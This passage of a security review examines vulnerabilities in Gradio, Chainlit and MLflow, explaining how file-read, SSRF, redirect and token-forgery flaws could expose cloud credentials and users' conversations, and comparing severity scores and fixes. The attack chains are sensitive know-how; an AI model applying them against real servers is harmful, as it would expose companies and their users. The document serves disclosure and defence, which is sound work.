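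Digregorio and colleagues warn that safer defaults have limits, because lists of permitted items need constant maintenance and strict rules can leave users to approve the exceptions themselves, as Skops does. They recommend that developers keep insecure older options switched off until a user deliberately enables them, with a clear warning. The option's name also matters. Skops added a setting called "allow_pickle", which makes clear what the developer is permitting, while Google's security team conceded that "safe_mode" was "maybe a poor name".

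## Gradio flaws disclosed after the audit

Gradio 5 came out on 9 October 2024 with fixes for the auditors' findings. Four weeks later, another file-reading flaw, in the file and upload button components, became public (CVE-2024-51751). In October 2026, the index *gradio — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories* listed 29 CVEs for Gradio. Twelve were published on the same day as the audit's advisories, and twelve are newer. The index omits six flaws that huntr dates between November 2024 and January 2025, so at least 18 have become public since the audit.

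The table lists 11 of the Gradio flaws disclosed after the audit. For each one, the last column gives evidence that the affected feature was already in Gradio when the auditors read the code in July 2024.

| Date | Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in | CVSS 3 score | Sign that the feature predates the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Jan 2025 | CVE-2024-12217: reading blocked files on Windows | All | None listed | 5.3 | Finding 4 affected the same blocklist |
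| 14 Jan 2025 | CVE-2025-23042: reading blocked files by changing letter case | Before 5.6.0 | 5.6.0 | 7.5 | The same |
| 29 May 2025 | CVE-2025-5320: weak cross-origin check | Up to 5.29.1, perhaps later | None listed | 3.7 | Findings 1 and 2 were in the same check |
| 30 May 2025 | CVE-2025-48889: copying files through flagging | Probably before 5.31.0 | Probably 5.31.0 | 5.3 | Flagging had a CVE in 2022 |
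| 27 Feb 2026 | CVE-2026-27167: login that leaks a token | 4.16.0 to 6.5.1 | 6.6.0 | 0 or 5.9 | First affected version |
| 27 Feb 2026 | CVE-2026-28416: SSRF through a loaded Space | Before 6.6.0 | 6.6.0 | 8.2 or 8.6 | Report on the same proxy, March 2024 |
| 27 Feb 2026 | CVE-2026-28415: open redirect at login | Before 6.6.0 | 6.6.0, again in 6.16.0 | 4.3 | Report on the same parameter, February 2024 |
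| 27 Feb 2026 | CVE-2026-28414: path traversal on Windows | Before 6.7.0, with Python 3.13 or later | 6.7.0 | 7.5 | Old check that a new Python version broke |
| 27 May 2026 | CVE-2026-48545: cookies shared between Spaces | Before 6.15.0 | 6.15.0 | 6.8 | Same proxy as CVE-2026-28416 |
| 1 July 2026 | CVE-2026-49119: path traversal in the file browser | Before 6.16.0 | 6.16.0 | 7.5 | Component older than 4.37.1 |
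| 8 July 2026 | CVE-2026-59806: redirect and SSRF in the file endpoint | Before 6.20.0 | 6.20.0 | 7.4 | Report on the same endpoint, 2024 |

All 11 features existed before the audit, but some of the flaws may have been introduced later. Vulnerability databases often list every version before the fix as affected without testing the older ones, so their version ranges don't establish when a flaw first appeared.

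### A login button that gave away the owner's token

Gradio's login button lets users sign in with their Hugging Face account. Gradio simulates this login when an application runs outside Spaces, so developers can test their work. From version 4.16.0, the simulated login used the Hugging Face token stored on the developer's machine.

Marta is building a translation application on an office computer. While she is its only visitor, the stand-in login harmlessly gives her own token back to her. Once she opens the application to the whole office, the server sends her token in a cookie to the browser of everyone who uses the login button.

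The server signed this cookie so it could detect changes, but did not encrypt it, so anyone who held the cookie could read it. The signing key was the same fixed text in every such installation. GCVE reproduces GitHub's advisory, which describes both weaknesses. Stealing the token did not require the fixed key, but the key could have let someone forge a cookie that the server would accept.

The theft required four conditions. The application had to use a Gradio login component, and the attacker had to be able to reach it, which a share link allowed. The machine running the application had to hold a Hugging Face token, and the developer had to have left the login secret unset, which is the default outside Spaces. Most Gradio applications don't meet all four conditions, but a developer who logs in to Hugging Face to download a model and then shares a test version with colleagues could easily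 do so.

The security company Tenable reported the flaw on 11 February 2026, and Gradio fixed it in version 6.6.0, released six days later. The fix is listed in Gradio's changelog as "Oauth fixes". For people who could not upgrade, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-27167* recommended using a firewall to limit access to the login address to trusted networks.

The affected versions include 5.0.0, the release whose fixes the auditors had checked. Finding 23 also concerned applications with this kind of login, so the auditors had examined at least part of how the login worked.

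### A hostile Space on the trusted list

A developer can build an application around someone else's Space by having Gradio load it. A museum's developer might load a Space that reads old handwriting and put the museum's name on the page. Before version 6.6.0, the owner of the Space could use this to reach the museum's internal network (CVE-2026-28416):

1. The museum's application starts and downloads the Space's settings.
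2. The settings contain an address for fetching data. The Space's owner has entered the address of a machine inside the museum's network.
3. Gradio adds this address to the application's list of trusted addresses.
4. The attacker visits the museum's application and asks its proxy, an endpoint that fetches pages on a visitor's behalf, for a page at that address.
5. The proxy finds the machine on the trusted list, fetches the page and returns it.

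Every Gradio application had this proxy, and its check worked as intended. The mistake was in step 3, where Gradio let the Space's owner choose which hosts the museum's proxy trusted. Corgea's *Gradio has SSRF via Malicious `proxy_url` Injection in `gr.load()` Config Processing* explains that on a cloud machine, the attacker could choose the cloud metadata service and obtain credentials for the museum's account. If the application had a login, the proxy required it, which would have kept out attackers without an account.

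The developer could hardly have noticed the attack, because the Space could read handwriting well. The Space's owner could also have changed the settings after many people had started using it.

Gradio's repair checks the host in the address before adding it to the list. Three months later, another flaw in the proxy became public (CVE-2026-48545). The proxy stored cookies from different Spaces together, so a hostile Space could set a cookie that Gradio then sent to someone else's Space. Version 6.15.0 keeps each Space's cookies separate, and 6.15.1 added a test for the earlier repair. Before the audit, in March 2024, huntr had published a $750 report that an attacker could make Gradio fetch arbitrary addresses through the proxy (CVE-2024-2206).

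### A check that Python 3.13 broke

On Windows, a full file path normally starts with a drive, such as C:. A path can also start with a slash and no drive, and Windows then starts from the top of the current drive. Python has a function that checks whether a path is absolute, meaning that it does not depend on the current folder. Up to version 3.12, it counted both kinds as absolute, but from version 3.13 it counts only the first kind.

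Gradio tried to keep users inside a permitted folder by refusing absolute paths and joining all others to the folder's path. Under Python 3.13, a path that began with a slash and named no drive passed this check. But when Python joins such a path to a folder, it keeps only the drive and discards the rest of the folder's path. The resulting path could point to any file on that drive that Gradio had permission to read.

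According to OSV's *GHSA-39mp-8hj3-5c49* (2026), an attacker needed no account, even if the application had a login. The flaw was in the endpoint for static files such as icons and style sheets, which a browser presumably needs to display the login page. Gradio 6.7.0 fixed the flaw by refusing any path that begins with a slash, regardless of what Python's function returns.

Python 3.13 came out on 7 October 2024, three months after the audit and two days before Gradio 5. The auditors could therefore have read this check, tested it on the Python version available at the time and correctly found it safe, since the new version made it fail without any change to Gradio's code.

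A huntr report dated 2 December 2024 may have identified the same mistake almost 15 months before the advisory. According to its title, safe_join, the Gradio function that contained this check, "is flawed in windows OS" and allows path traversal, but the title alone does not establish that the mistake is the same. Huntr marked the report "informative" and paid nothing.

### An unchecked address in the file endpoint

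Before version 6.20.0, if a request to Gradio's file endpoint named a web address instead of a file, the server redirected the visitor to that address without checking it (CVE-2026-59806).

This could harm visitors to a Gradio application and companies whose servers connect to one. A visitor to a hospital's application might receive a link that begins with the hospital's real address but leads to a copy of its login page on the attacker's site. Security specialists call this an open redirect. A company's server might automatically collect results from somebody else's application. If a result points to the file endpoint and the endpoint redirects to an internal address, the server may follow it into the company's own network. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59806* (2026) gives cloud credentials as an example of what an attacker could retrieve this way.

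Since version 6.20.0, Gradio's server has fetched the address itself and passed the content on, instead of redirecting. The code that fetches it refuses internal destinations. This protects the visitor and the company's program, but the Gradio server now makes requests to addresses that strangers choose. A gap in the filter would give attackers the kind of access that the auditors reported in finding 3.

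Gradio's developers had long known about this endpoint's redirects. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1419* (2026) describes how an attacker could use them to find which services were running on an internal network. Despite its 2026 number, the record appears to match a huntr report from April 2024. On 1 October 2024, eight days before the release of Gradio 5, huntr listed another redirect flaw that involved encoding the address differently. Each report earned $125.

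### Blocked files, origins and flagging

Two of the flaws from early 2025 allowed access to files that a developer had explicitly blocked. Gradio compared the requested name with the blocked one, but Windows accepts several names for one file, so a request could bypass the block by using a different name. One flaw, CVE-2025-23042, involved changing the letter case of the name, and Gradio fixed it in version 5.6.0. The other used a Windows notation for additional data stored with a file. Snyk's *gradio@6.5.0 vulnerabilities* lists no fixed version for it.

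CVE-2025-5320 was a flaw in Gradio's check on requests from other websites, and it involved the check's list of names for the local machine. The audit had found "null" in the same list. A user called superboy-zjc reported a bypass to huntr in February 2025, more than three months before the flaw received its CVE number. Snyk lists no fixed version for this flaw either, while OSV gives 5.29.1 as the last affected version. The missing entry may only mean that nobody recorded the fix, but it leaves developers unable to tell whether upgrading helps.

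Flagging lets users mark a result, such as a wrong translation, so that the application saves it for the developer. An attacker could use it to make the server copy files unrelated to the result (CVE-2025-48889). One huntr report on flagging also mentions denial of service, which makes an application unavailable. Snyk's *gradio vulnerabilities* lists a file-upload flaw fixed in version 5.31.0 that is probably CVE-2025-48889.

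CVE-2026-49119 was a flaw in FileExplorer, a component that lets users browse one folder and select files. FileExplorer checked paths when it listed the folder's contents, but not when it received the user's selection. MITRE's *Gradio < 6.16.0 Path Traversal via FileExplorer.preprocess()* (2026) explains that a path outside the folder replaced the permitted one, so the application could read or reveal the file at that path. The fix applies the existing check to the selection. According to Safety, which tracks flaws in Python packages, the component existed well before Gradio 5.

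Four of the six huntr flaws missing from the index let an attacker crash or stall the server, for example with a small compressed file that expands to an enormous size. None of the auditors' five main questions about the server concerned availability. They did use Regexploit, a tool that looks for text-matching rules that can stall a program, but in December 2024 huntr paid $750 for a report of a rule that could stall the server.

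### Which findings came back

None of the later records describes one of the auditors' original attacks working again after its repair. The new flaws are mostly near the old ones:

| Audit finding | Later flaw | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2: requests from other websites | CVE-2025-5320 | The same check |
| 3: fetching any address | CVE-2026-28416 and CVE-2026-59806 | The same class, in other endpoints |
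| 4: bypassing the folder check | CVE-2024-12217 and CVE-2025-23042 | The same blocklist |
| 7 and 8: path traversal | CVE-2026-49119 | The same class, in another component |
| 9: home-made path functions | CVE-2026-28414 | The weakness that the auditors warned about |
| 23: applications with an external login | CVE-2026-27167 and CVE-2026-28415 | The same feature, with different mistakes |

The auditors should have rated Finding 9 higher than informational. They warned that Gradio's own path functions could miss unusual cases, and CVE-2026-28414 was one. A widely used library could have contained the same mistake, but it would have had many more users to report it once Python changed.

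Gradio also fixed finding 3 too narrowly. In version 6.16.0, released in 2026, the developers had to fix more components that fetched addresses without the protected function, including those for images and streamed audio. The index lists no CVE number for these fixes. Attackers could not have exploited these flaws if every outgoing request had gone through the protected function since 2024.

The open redirect at login (CVE-2026-28415) came back after a repair that was not part of the audit. After a login, Gradio sent the user to an address taken from the link they had followed. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-65* (2026), version 6.6.0 was supposed to remove the name of any other website from that address. The repair failed if the address began with extra slashes, because Python and the browser interpreted them differently. Version 6.16.0 reduces them to a single slash.

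### One flaw, several scores

The severity scores for these flaws differ by more than any developer could reasonably ignore:

| Flaw | Scores |
|---|---|
| CVE-2026-27167 | 0 (GitHub), 5.9 (OSV), "High" (Tenable) |
| CVE-2026-28416 | 8.2 (GitLab), 8.6 (Intruder) |
| CVE-2026-49119 | 7.5 under CVSS 3.1, 8.7 under CVSS 4.0 (both VulnCheck) |
| CVE-2026-59806 | 7.4 under CVSS 3.1, 4.9 under CVSS 4.0 (both VulnCheck) |

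The token flaw's scores of 0 and 5.9 differ only because the scorers disagreed about the harm to confidentiality. Both considered the attack difficult, which lowers one factor in the formula from 0.77 to 0.44 and gives an exploitability of 2.22. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-63* (2026) rates the harm to confidentiality as high, so the impact is 3.60 and the total rounds up to 5.9. In the CVE Program's record, GitHub rated all three kinds of harm as none, which makes the score 0 however easy the attack is. According to the same record, an attacker can steal the owner's token, so the 0 is very hard to defend. A company that used this score and filtered out flaws below 4.0 would not have seen this one.

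The two scores for CVE-2026-28416 are closer. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28416* (2026) counts some harm to integrity and treats all the harm as affecting Gradio itself. The figures from Intruder, a security company, suggest that its score counts harm to other systems instead. GitLab also scores the attack as needing no help from another person, although a developer first has to load the hostile Space.

CVE-2026-59806 allows a cleaner comparison because one organisation produced both scores. The version 3.1 ratings, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-56568 · Gradio App · Gradio* (2026), record high harm to confidentiality and raise the score because the harm extends beyond Gradio. Version 4.0 rates harm to Gradio and harm to other systems separately. VulnCheck's *Gradio < 6.20.0* lists the high harm only for other systems, and lists only low harm to integrity for Gradio itself. It also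 records that the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, which version 3.1 does not rate separately.

The FileExplorer flaw harms the Gradio server directly and needs no special conditions, and its score rises from 7.5 to 8.7 under version 4.0. The gap between the two flaws is therefore 3.8 points under version 4.0, up from 0.1. The difference affects the advice people receive. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-49119* (2026) recommends upgrading "soon", while OffSeq's *CVE-2026-59806* (2026) recommends upgrading "when convenient".

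The lower score for CVE-2026-59806 is fair for someone protecting only their own Gradio server but misleading for a company whose programs collect files from other people's applications, since those programs are the "other systems". In November 2026, OffSeq knew of no attacks using either flaw and estimated the chance of one within 30 days at 0.6% for FileExplorer and 0.4% for the file endpoint.

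Automatic scoring is another source of disagreement. The index of Gradio's flaws labels its scores for the audit's twelve CVEs as AI-generated. It scores the unchecked download of the share-link client at 8.8, while the official CVSS 4.0 score is 2.1. The AI's score seems to better reflect the danger of running a stranger's program, but a reader who misses the small label could mistake it for an official score.

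### Why the audit did not prevent them

The auditors missed the token leak, the hostile Space and the FileExplorer flaw, probably because they had only four weeks of effort to cover the server, the sharing service and the release process. The affected features already existed, and there is no sign that anyone had reported these mistakes. FileExplorer is the clearest example, because one of its methods had the right check and the other did not. An auditor who compared the two would have seen the gap, but Gradio has dozens of components.

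More auditing would have helped less with the two redirect flaws, because people had already found these weaknesses and others had judged them unimportant. In February 2024, five months before the audit, someone reported to huntr that the login accepted an unchecked address in the same parameter as CVE-2026-28415. Huntr marked the report "not applicable". Reports of the redirects in the file endpoint earned small rewards, but the redirects remained for two years. An open redirect is often unimportant on its own, but programs as well as people now follow links from Gradio applications.

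Only CVE-2026-28414 clearly results from a change in the software Gradio runs on. An audit cannot prevent such a flaw because it covers one version of the code, running on the software available at the time. Running the security tests on each new Python version, on both Windows and Linux, would have had a good chance of catching this one.

Surprisingly few of the CVEs come from new features, but Gradio's changelog does list security changes to them. Version 6.17.0 added Workflow, a visual tool for connecting models. Version 6.24.0 then limited which files a workflow could include and kept web pages opened in it away from the application's own address, which is the usual defence against cross-site scripting. Version 6.27.0 limited the files that a workflow sends to other models and Spaces. Since version 6.32.0, if an application has a login, Gradio also requires one for its MCP server, which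 lets AI agents use the application as a tool. The earlier gap resembles finding 23, in which a login protected the page but not every endpoint. The index, whose newest entry is from July 2026, has no CVE for any of these changes, so counting CVEs understates how many flaws come from new code.

The index lists no new Gradio flaws for nine months after May 2025, then eight in less than five months. A growing number of people looking for flaws could explain when these were found, but not why they existed. Such an uneven record is weak evidence of whether Gradio became more or less secure over that period.

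### Finders, AI tools and later audits

Several unconnected people found the Gradio flaws disclosed in 2026. Tenable reported the token leak, and VulnCheck credits George Chen with finding the flaw in the file endpoint. Aakash Japi found the open redirect at login, according to Snyk's *Open Redirect Affecting gradio package* (2026). Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54771 · Gradio · Gradio* (2026) credits abidlabs, the Gradio developer who wrote the origin check in 2024, with finding the FileExplorer flaw.

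He also made the other two security fixes in version 6.16.0, to the login redirect and to the components that fetched addresses. The three changes have consecutive numbers in NewReleases' *github gradio-app/gradio gradio@6.16.0*, which suggests he was searching systematically for old mistakes rather than responding to separate reports.

An AI model helped with at least one of these repairs. The commit for the login redirect, in SemanticDiff's *fix: open-redirect bypass in oauth._redirect_to_target*, lists Claude Opus 4.8 as co-author. The commit also includes a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, the kind of safeguard Trail of Bits had recommended. It does not indicate whether the model also found the flaw, and the advisories for the other flaws do not mention AI tools.

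Gradio's changelog up to version 6.32.0 mentions no second outside audit. Workflow and the MCP server are newer than the code Trail of Bits examined in July 2024.

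## Chainlit: two flaws in a chatbot framework

Chainlit is a Python framework for chatbots. The developer writes a function that runs whenever a user sends a message, and Chainlit supplies the chat page, the server and optional features such as login and stored conversations. In *ChainLeak*, Zaban and Shani (2026) describe two flaws they found in Chainlit for the security company Zafran. One let users read files on the server (CVE-2026-22218), and the other let them make the server fetch web addresses (CVE-2026-22219). Gradio has had both kinds of flaw, but a company's chatbot often holds more worth stealing, because it may have access to internal data and store users' questions.

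Developers were downloading Chainlit about 700,000 times a month when the flaws became public, and The Hacker News (2026) put total downloads at 7.3 million. Zafran found Chainlit servers on the open internet that belonged to large companies and academic institutions, but did not say how many. The company that created Chainlit stepped back from development in May 2025. Volunteers now review the code, publish releases and handle security, according to Chainlit's package page.

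### A form that could name any file

An element in Chainlit is content attached to a message, such as an image or a PDF. Developers can also write custom elements, which are small interactive displays inside the chat. An example in Chainlit's documentation shows the status of a ticket. A custom element can take user input and save its state on the server, so the browser must be able to send the server an updated version.

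Suppose a travel insurer's chatbot shows customers a claim form as a custom element. When a customer enters the date on which her suitcase disappeared, her browser sends the updated element to the server. Every element also has fields for a file path and a web address, because Chainlit can take an element's contents from either. The claim form needs neither, but an attacker can fill them in:

| Field | Customer's update | Attacker's update | Did the server check it? |
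|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Custom | Custom | Yes |
| File path | Empty | A private file on the server | No |
| Web address | Empty | An internal address | No |

If the path field named a file, the server copied that file into the user's session, where Chainlit keeps the files the user may download. It then returned an identifier that the attacker used to download the copy. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22218* (2026) confirms that this worked for any file the Chainlit service had permission to read.

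The record classifies the flaw as path traversal, although the attacker did not need to use "../" to move up through folders. The flaw most closely resembles the method in old Gradio versions that copied any file into the temporary folder. In both frameworks, the copying code was safe until another part of the framework let browser users, not just the developer's program, choose the file.

### A server that stored what it fetched

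The attacker could exploit the second flaw with the same kind of update, using the web address field. The flaw affected only applications that store their data through SQLAlchemy, a Python library for working with databases. Chainlit's official storage option uses PostgreSQL, and another uses Amazon's DynamoDB.

The SQLAlchemy code fetched the address and saved the response with the application's storage provider, typically a cloud file service. When the attacker requested the element, the server produced a link to the saved copy, so the attacker could read the whole response, as in finding 3 of the Gradio audit. The server sent only GET requests, and the attacker could not add headers (extra lines of information) to them.

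### From one file to other people's accounts

An attacker would probably start with the file that contains the server's environment variables, as in the Gradio attacks. In a Chainlit application, these variables can include keys for model services, the database's address and password, and the keys Chainlit uses to save files in the cloud. An attacker with the cloud keys may be able to open storage, secrets and models unrelated to the chatbot.

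On Amazon's cloud, an attacker can also use the second flaw to get credentials from the cloud metadata service. This works only with the older version of the service, which answers a simple GET request. The newer version first requires a different type of request and then a header with a temporary token, and the attacker can't send either. Requiring the newer version therefore prevents this attack, but the attacker can still use the first flaw to read the keys in the environment variables.

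An attacker can also do more by combining the two flaws. The environment variables may contain the names and addresses of internal services, which the attacker can then contact through the server.

Another environment variable holds the secret for login tokens. When a user logs in, Chainlit creates a token that identifies the user, signs it with this secret, and checks the signature on each later request, as LINAGORA's *Chainlit Authentication* explains. An attacker who steals the secret can make a token for another user, and the server will accept it because the signature is valid.

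The attacker also needs that user's identifier, which they could take from a leaked database or, if the company uses email addresses as identifiers, guess. A strong password does not protect the victim, because the attacker bypasses the login page. Sessions expire after 15 days by default, according to Chainlit's documentation, but the attacker can make another token.

LINAGORA's own application comes with a default secret, printed in its public instructions, which LINAGORA recommends changing before real use. If an installation still uses the default, anyone who has read the instructions could forge tokens for it without stealing the secret, much as they could with the fixed signing key in Gradio's simulated login.

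Reading conversations can be easier than taking over accounts. Many chatbots use LangChain, a library that connects a model to prompts, tools and data. LangChain can cache prompts and responses to answer repeated questions without running the model again. In a Chainlit application, this cache is one file for all users. An attacker who downloads it gets everyone's questions and answers, and can follow new conversations by downloading it every day. In the insurer's case, these might include the illnesses that made customers cancel their trips.

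Chainlit leaves this kind of caching off by default, so an attacker can get conversations from the cache only if the application's developers switched it on. But if an application uses SQLite, which keeps an entire database in one file, an attacker can download all its stored users and messages in the same way.

### What Zafran demonstrated

Zaban and Shani tested some of these steps and inferred others:

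| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The flaws exist in applications in use | Confirmed on internet-facing applications run by major companies |
| Reading other users' cached prompts and responses | Demonstrated with a working example |
| Reading environment variables | Described as possible, with no test reported |
| Forging another user's login token | Inferred |
| Using stolen keys to move through a cloud account | Inferred |

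The claim that an attacker can read the environment variables needs little further proof, because the flaw exposes any file the server can read, and Horizon3 had already read the same file through Gradio. Forging a token is also a small step, since the secret is used only to make tokens valid. The cloud takeover in Zafran's title is less certain. It requires an application that holds cloud credentials with broad permissions, and Zaban and Shani do not describe taking over any account. They also do not name the companies or explain how much they tested on the companies' servers.

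### Why a login may protect little

The official records for both flaws describe the attacker as an "authenticated client", meaning someone who has logged in. But Chainlit's *Overview* states that applications are public by default, and developers have to add a login themselves. Zaban and Shani do not discuss whether a visitor could exploit the flaws in an application without a login. The unchecked fields have nothing to do with the login, so the owner of a public application should assume that any visitor could exploit them.

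For applications with a login, the risk depends on who can get an account. Chainlit lets developers use passwords, accounts from services such as Google, or a header that identifies the user, and developers write the function that determines who is admitted. If the insurer admits anyone with a Google account, an attacker can create one for free and log in within minutes. The login still keeps each customer's conversations separate and records which account sent the harmful request, but that record is of little use if the attacker made the account under a false name.

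A login limited to employees is a much better defence, because an outsider then needs a stolen password or a cooperative employee. The flaws would still give every employee with a chatbot account access to the server's keys and perhaps to colleagues' conversations.

Requiring even an ordinary account can discourage mass attacks, in which a program sends the same request to thousands of servers, because the program would have to register on each one first. A similar flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, required no account, so a single request let anyone read the key that signs Langflow's login tokens. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) counted 275 internet addresses sending matching requests between 19 and 31 August 2026.

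There appears to be no public report of an attack through either Chainlit flaw. On 21 January 2026, CISA noted a proof of concept for the file-reading flaw but no attacks. It had recorded no exploitation of the other flaw the day before. Later that month, Tenable's *CVE-2026-22218* (2026) showed a 0.026% predicted chance of exploitation. This is somewhat reassuring, but a company may never notice a malicious customer downloading a file, because the attack uses ordinary chatbot features.

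### Severity scores

Zafran calls both flaws critical, but none of the published scores reaches 9.0:

| Flaw | CVSS 3 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22218: reading files | 6.5 (CERT.hr), 7.5 (Tenable) | 7.1 (VulnCheck) |
| CVE-2026-22219: fetching addresses | 7.7 (GitLab) | 8.3 (VulnCheck) |

The two version 3 scores for the file-reading flaw differ only over whether the attacker needs an account. In *CVE-2026-22218*, Croatia's computer emergency team, CERT.hr, assumes that an ordinary account is needed, which lowers one factor in the formula from 0.85 to 0.62 and the exploitability score from 3.89 to 2.84. Tenable assumes that no account is needed. If anyone can register, Tenable's score is closer to the real risk, even though it does not match the official description.

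GitLab's *CVE-2026-22219* (2026) and MITRE's *CVE-2026-22219* (2026) give the second flaw higher scores because it can harm systems beyond Chainlit, such as the internal services it contacts. The scores are based on an application that uses SQLAlchemy, though many do not. They also leave out the harm an attacker can do elsewhere with keys stolen through the first flaw, which lets attackers read files. The first flaw is therefore more urgent for most owners, despite its lower score.

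### Disclosure and repair

Zafran reported the flaws on 23 November 2025. Chainlit's maintainers acknowledged the report on 9 December and released a fix in version 2.9.4 on 24 December, 31 days after the report, which was quick for a volunteer project. VulnCheck assigned the CVE numbers on 6 January and published them on 19 January. Zafran published its account the next day.

For the 26 days between the release and the CVE records, the fix was public, but scanners that search for CVE numbers could not warn anyone. An attacker could have compared the old and new code to find the mistake. Some developers also had a reason to delay updating, because version 2.9.4 required a database change in any application that stores conversations.

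According to the security company Aikido, the server has sanitized the data in a custom element before using it since version 2.9.4, so a browser can no longer add a file path or web address. This one repair fixed both flaws because both relied on the same update request. Zafran also offered filter rules for users who could not upgrade immediately. The rule it published, for a network monitoring tool, flags every update to a custom element, including updates to a customer's claim form.

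As with Gradio, owners should replace their keys after upgrading. They should also replace the secret that signs tokens, which logs out all users but makes any forged tokens useless.

Aikido lists versions 2.0.0 to 2.9.3 as affected, while MITRE lists everything before 2.9.4. Whichever is right, people still on version 1 have good reason to upgrade. The release notes in *pypi chainlit 1.3.1*, from October 2024, warn of a known flaw in elements that could give unauthorised access to files. The maintainers had tightened access in version 1.3.0, but this stopped elements from displaying in applications with a login, so they temporarily reversed the change and advised against using elements in production.

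Version 2.9.4 is no longer safe for every application. In August 2026 two more flaws became public in Chainlit's support for MCP, a standard way to connect chatbots to outside tools. Attackers can exploit both without logging in, but only in applications with MCP turned on. OSV's *CVE-2026-45019* (2026) describes another server-side request forgery flaw. It does not return the response, but it lets the attacker choose headers, which the earlier flaw did not.

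The other flaw is more serious because it lets a stranger run commands on the server. Chainlit checked which program a request would start but not the instructions passed to that program, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-45018* (2026). If the developer had not set a list of permitted programs, Chainlit allowed all of them. The record's ratings give a score of 9.8, well above either of Zafran's flaws. Chainlit fixed both in version 2.12.0.

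## MLflow: a bypassed protection used to steal cloud credentials

MLflow is a server where teams record how they trained their models and store the results. It also keeps a registry that shows which version of each model is in production. Unlike Gradio and Chainlit, it mainly serves the people who build models. Arghire put its downloads at more than 60 million a month in August 2026, over three times Gradio's figure for that month.

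An MLflow server usually needs credentials for other systems. CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* lists cloud storage, a database and often the machines that train and run the models. An intruder with these credentials might be able to copy a company's models or replace the version its customers use. When CrowdSec classified attacks on another MLflow flaw, it linked 79% of them to taking over infrastructure and 5% to stealing data.

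### Notifications to any address

Suppose a port uses MLflow to manage models that predict fog. Whenever the team registers a new version, MLflow notifies the program that deploys the models. To set up this notification, called a webhook, a user enters a web address and chooses an event. Each time the event happens, MLflow sends that address a POST request, which carries data. MLflow's *Webhooks* also describes a test function that immediately sends a sample notification and shows the user whether it worked.

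MLflow originally accepted any address (CVE-2026-2393), so an attacker could enter the address of a machine inside the server's network and the server would contact it. This flaw, called server-side request forgery, was also found in Gradio and Chainlit.

OSV's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026) lists versions before 3.9.0 as affected. But according to MLflow's advisory on the later flaw, reproduced in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-64849*, the address check first appeared in 3.10.0. A team that relied on OSV's record and upgraded only to 3.9.0 may therefore have had no protection. Version 3.10.0 came out on 20 February 2026, 80 days before the CVE record.

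### A check on the first address only

The new check required the address to use HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, and to lead to a machine on the public internet. To test the second requirement, MLflow used the name in the address to look up the machine's IP address (the number that identifies it on a network) and refused IP addresses reserved for internal use. MLflow ran the check when a user saved a webhook and again before each notification.

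However, MLflow did not check where the request went after that. An attacker could get around the protection with a public website of their own (CVE-2026-64849):

| Step | What happened | Did MLflow check the destination? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker entered their website as the webhook's address | Yes, and it was public |
| 2 | The attacker asked for a test notification | Yes, the same address again |
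| 3 | The website answered with a redirect to the cloud metadata service | No |
| 4 | MLflow followed the redirect and received temporary credentials | No |
| 5 | MLflow included the credentials in the test result | Not applicable |

A second weakness was that MLflow looked up the name once for the check and again when it connected, without comparing the answers. The owner of a name can change its IP address at any time, so an attacker could supply a public address for the first lookup and an internal one for the second. This attack is called DNS rebinding, after the system that translates names into IP addresses.

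The advisory describes redirects as the reliable method. With a changed lookup, the change had to happen at the right moment. The first connection had to use HTTPS, which many internal services do not offer, but a redirect could then lead to an unencrypted address.

The person who reported the flaw tested it on version 3.13.0 with default settings. MLflow rejected an internal address entered directly, which confirmed that the protection was on. It then followed a redirect to a service on the same machine and returned the made-up secret stored there. The tester had no cloud server, so the test did not involve real cloud credentials.

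### From a blind request to a readable one

When MLflow sends an ordinary notification, the person who set up the webhook does not see the reply. An attacker who redirects the notification can make the server contact an internal machine but learns little from this "blind" request.

A blind request can still do damage because some internal tools act on any POST request they receive. MLflow switched to a GET request, which asks for a page, when it followed the most common type of redirect, but two other types made it repeat the original POST request at the new address. The advisory warns that an attacker could use those two types to stop programs running in Docker or shut down other internal services.

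The test function made the flaw much more serious because it returned the text of the reply. This text can help users see why a notification failed, but it also let an attacker read internal pages through the MLflow server, including the one with the cloud credentials.

MLflow could have left the text out of the result with little effect on users. The example in its documentation displays only a status code and, if the test fails, an error message. This would have stopped attackers from reading credentials this way, but they could still have sent blind requests.

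As with Chainlit, Amazon's newer metadata service should prevent credential theft through this flaw, because it first requires a type of request that the redirects described in the advisory cannot produce. Attackers could still read other internal pages that respond to a simple GET request.

### Who could exploit it

MLflow does not require a login by default, so anyone who could reach a server with the default settings could create and test a webhook. If the owner has turned on MLflow's login, only administrators can.

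The official description was unclear about this at first. MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) has the August wording, which simply calls the test endpoint "unauthenticated". A company that required a login could have concluded that the login offered no protection. The amended description in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) states that the flaw does not bypass the login and gives 3.3.0 as the first affected version.

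A login helps only if outsiders cannot guess the administrator's password. CrowdSec advises owners to replace any default credentials in MLflow's login settings.

The two webhook flaws have very different severity scores, although the scorers rated the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability the same:

| Flaw | Account needed? | Harm beyond MLflow counted? | CVSS 3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
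| CVE-2026-2393: no check | Yes | No | 7.1 |
| CVE-2026-64849: check bypassed | No | Yes | 9.3 |

Changing only the first assumption would raise the score from 7.1 to 8.2. The rest of the gap comes from counting harm to other systems. Both assumptions behind the higher score also fit the earlier flaw on a default server, where webhooks needed no login and the target was another machine. So the 7.1 was probably too low, and a team that ranked repairs by score would have underestimated the earlier flaw.

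### Checking every connection

A sound repair has to check the machine that the server actually connects to, and do so for every connection. Simpler measures leave at least one of the two routes open:

| Measure | Stops redirects to internal machines? | Stops a changed name lookup? |
|---|---|---|
| Check the address before sending (3.10.0) | No | No |
| Refuse all redirects | Yes | No |
| Connect only to the IP address that passed the check, but follow redirects freely | No | Yes |
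| Check the IP address of each connection once it is open (3.15.0) | Yes | Yes |

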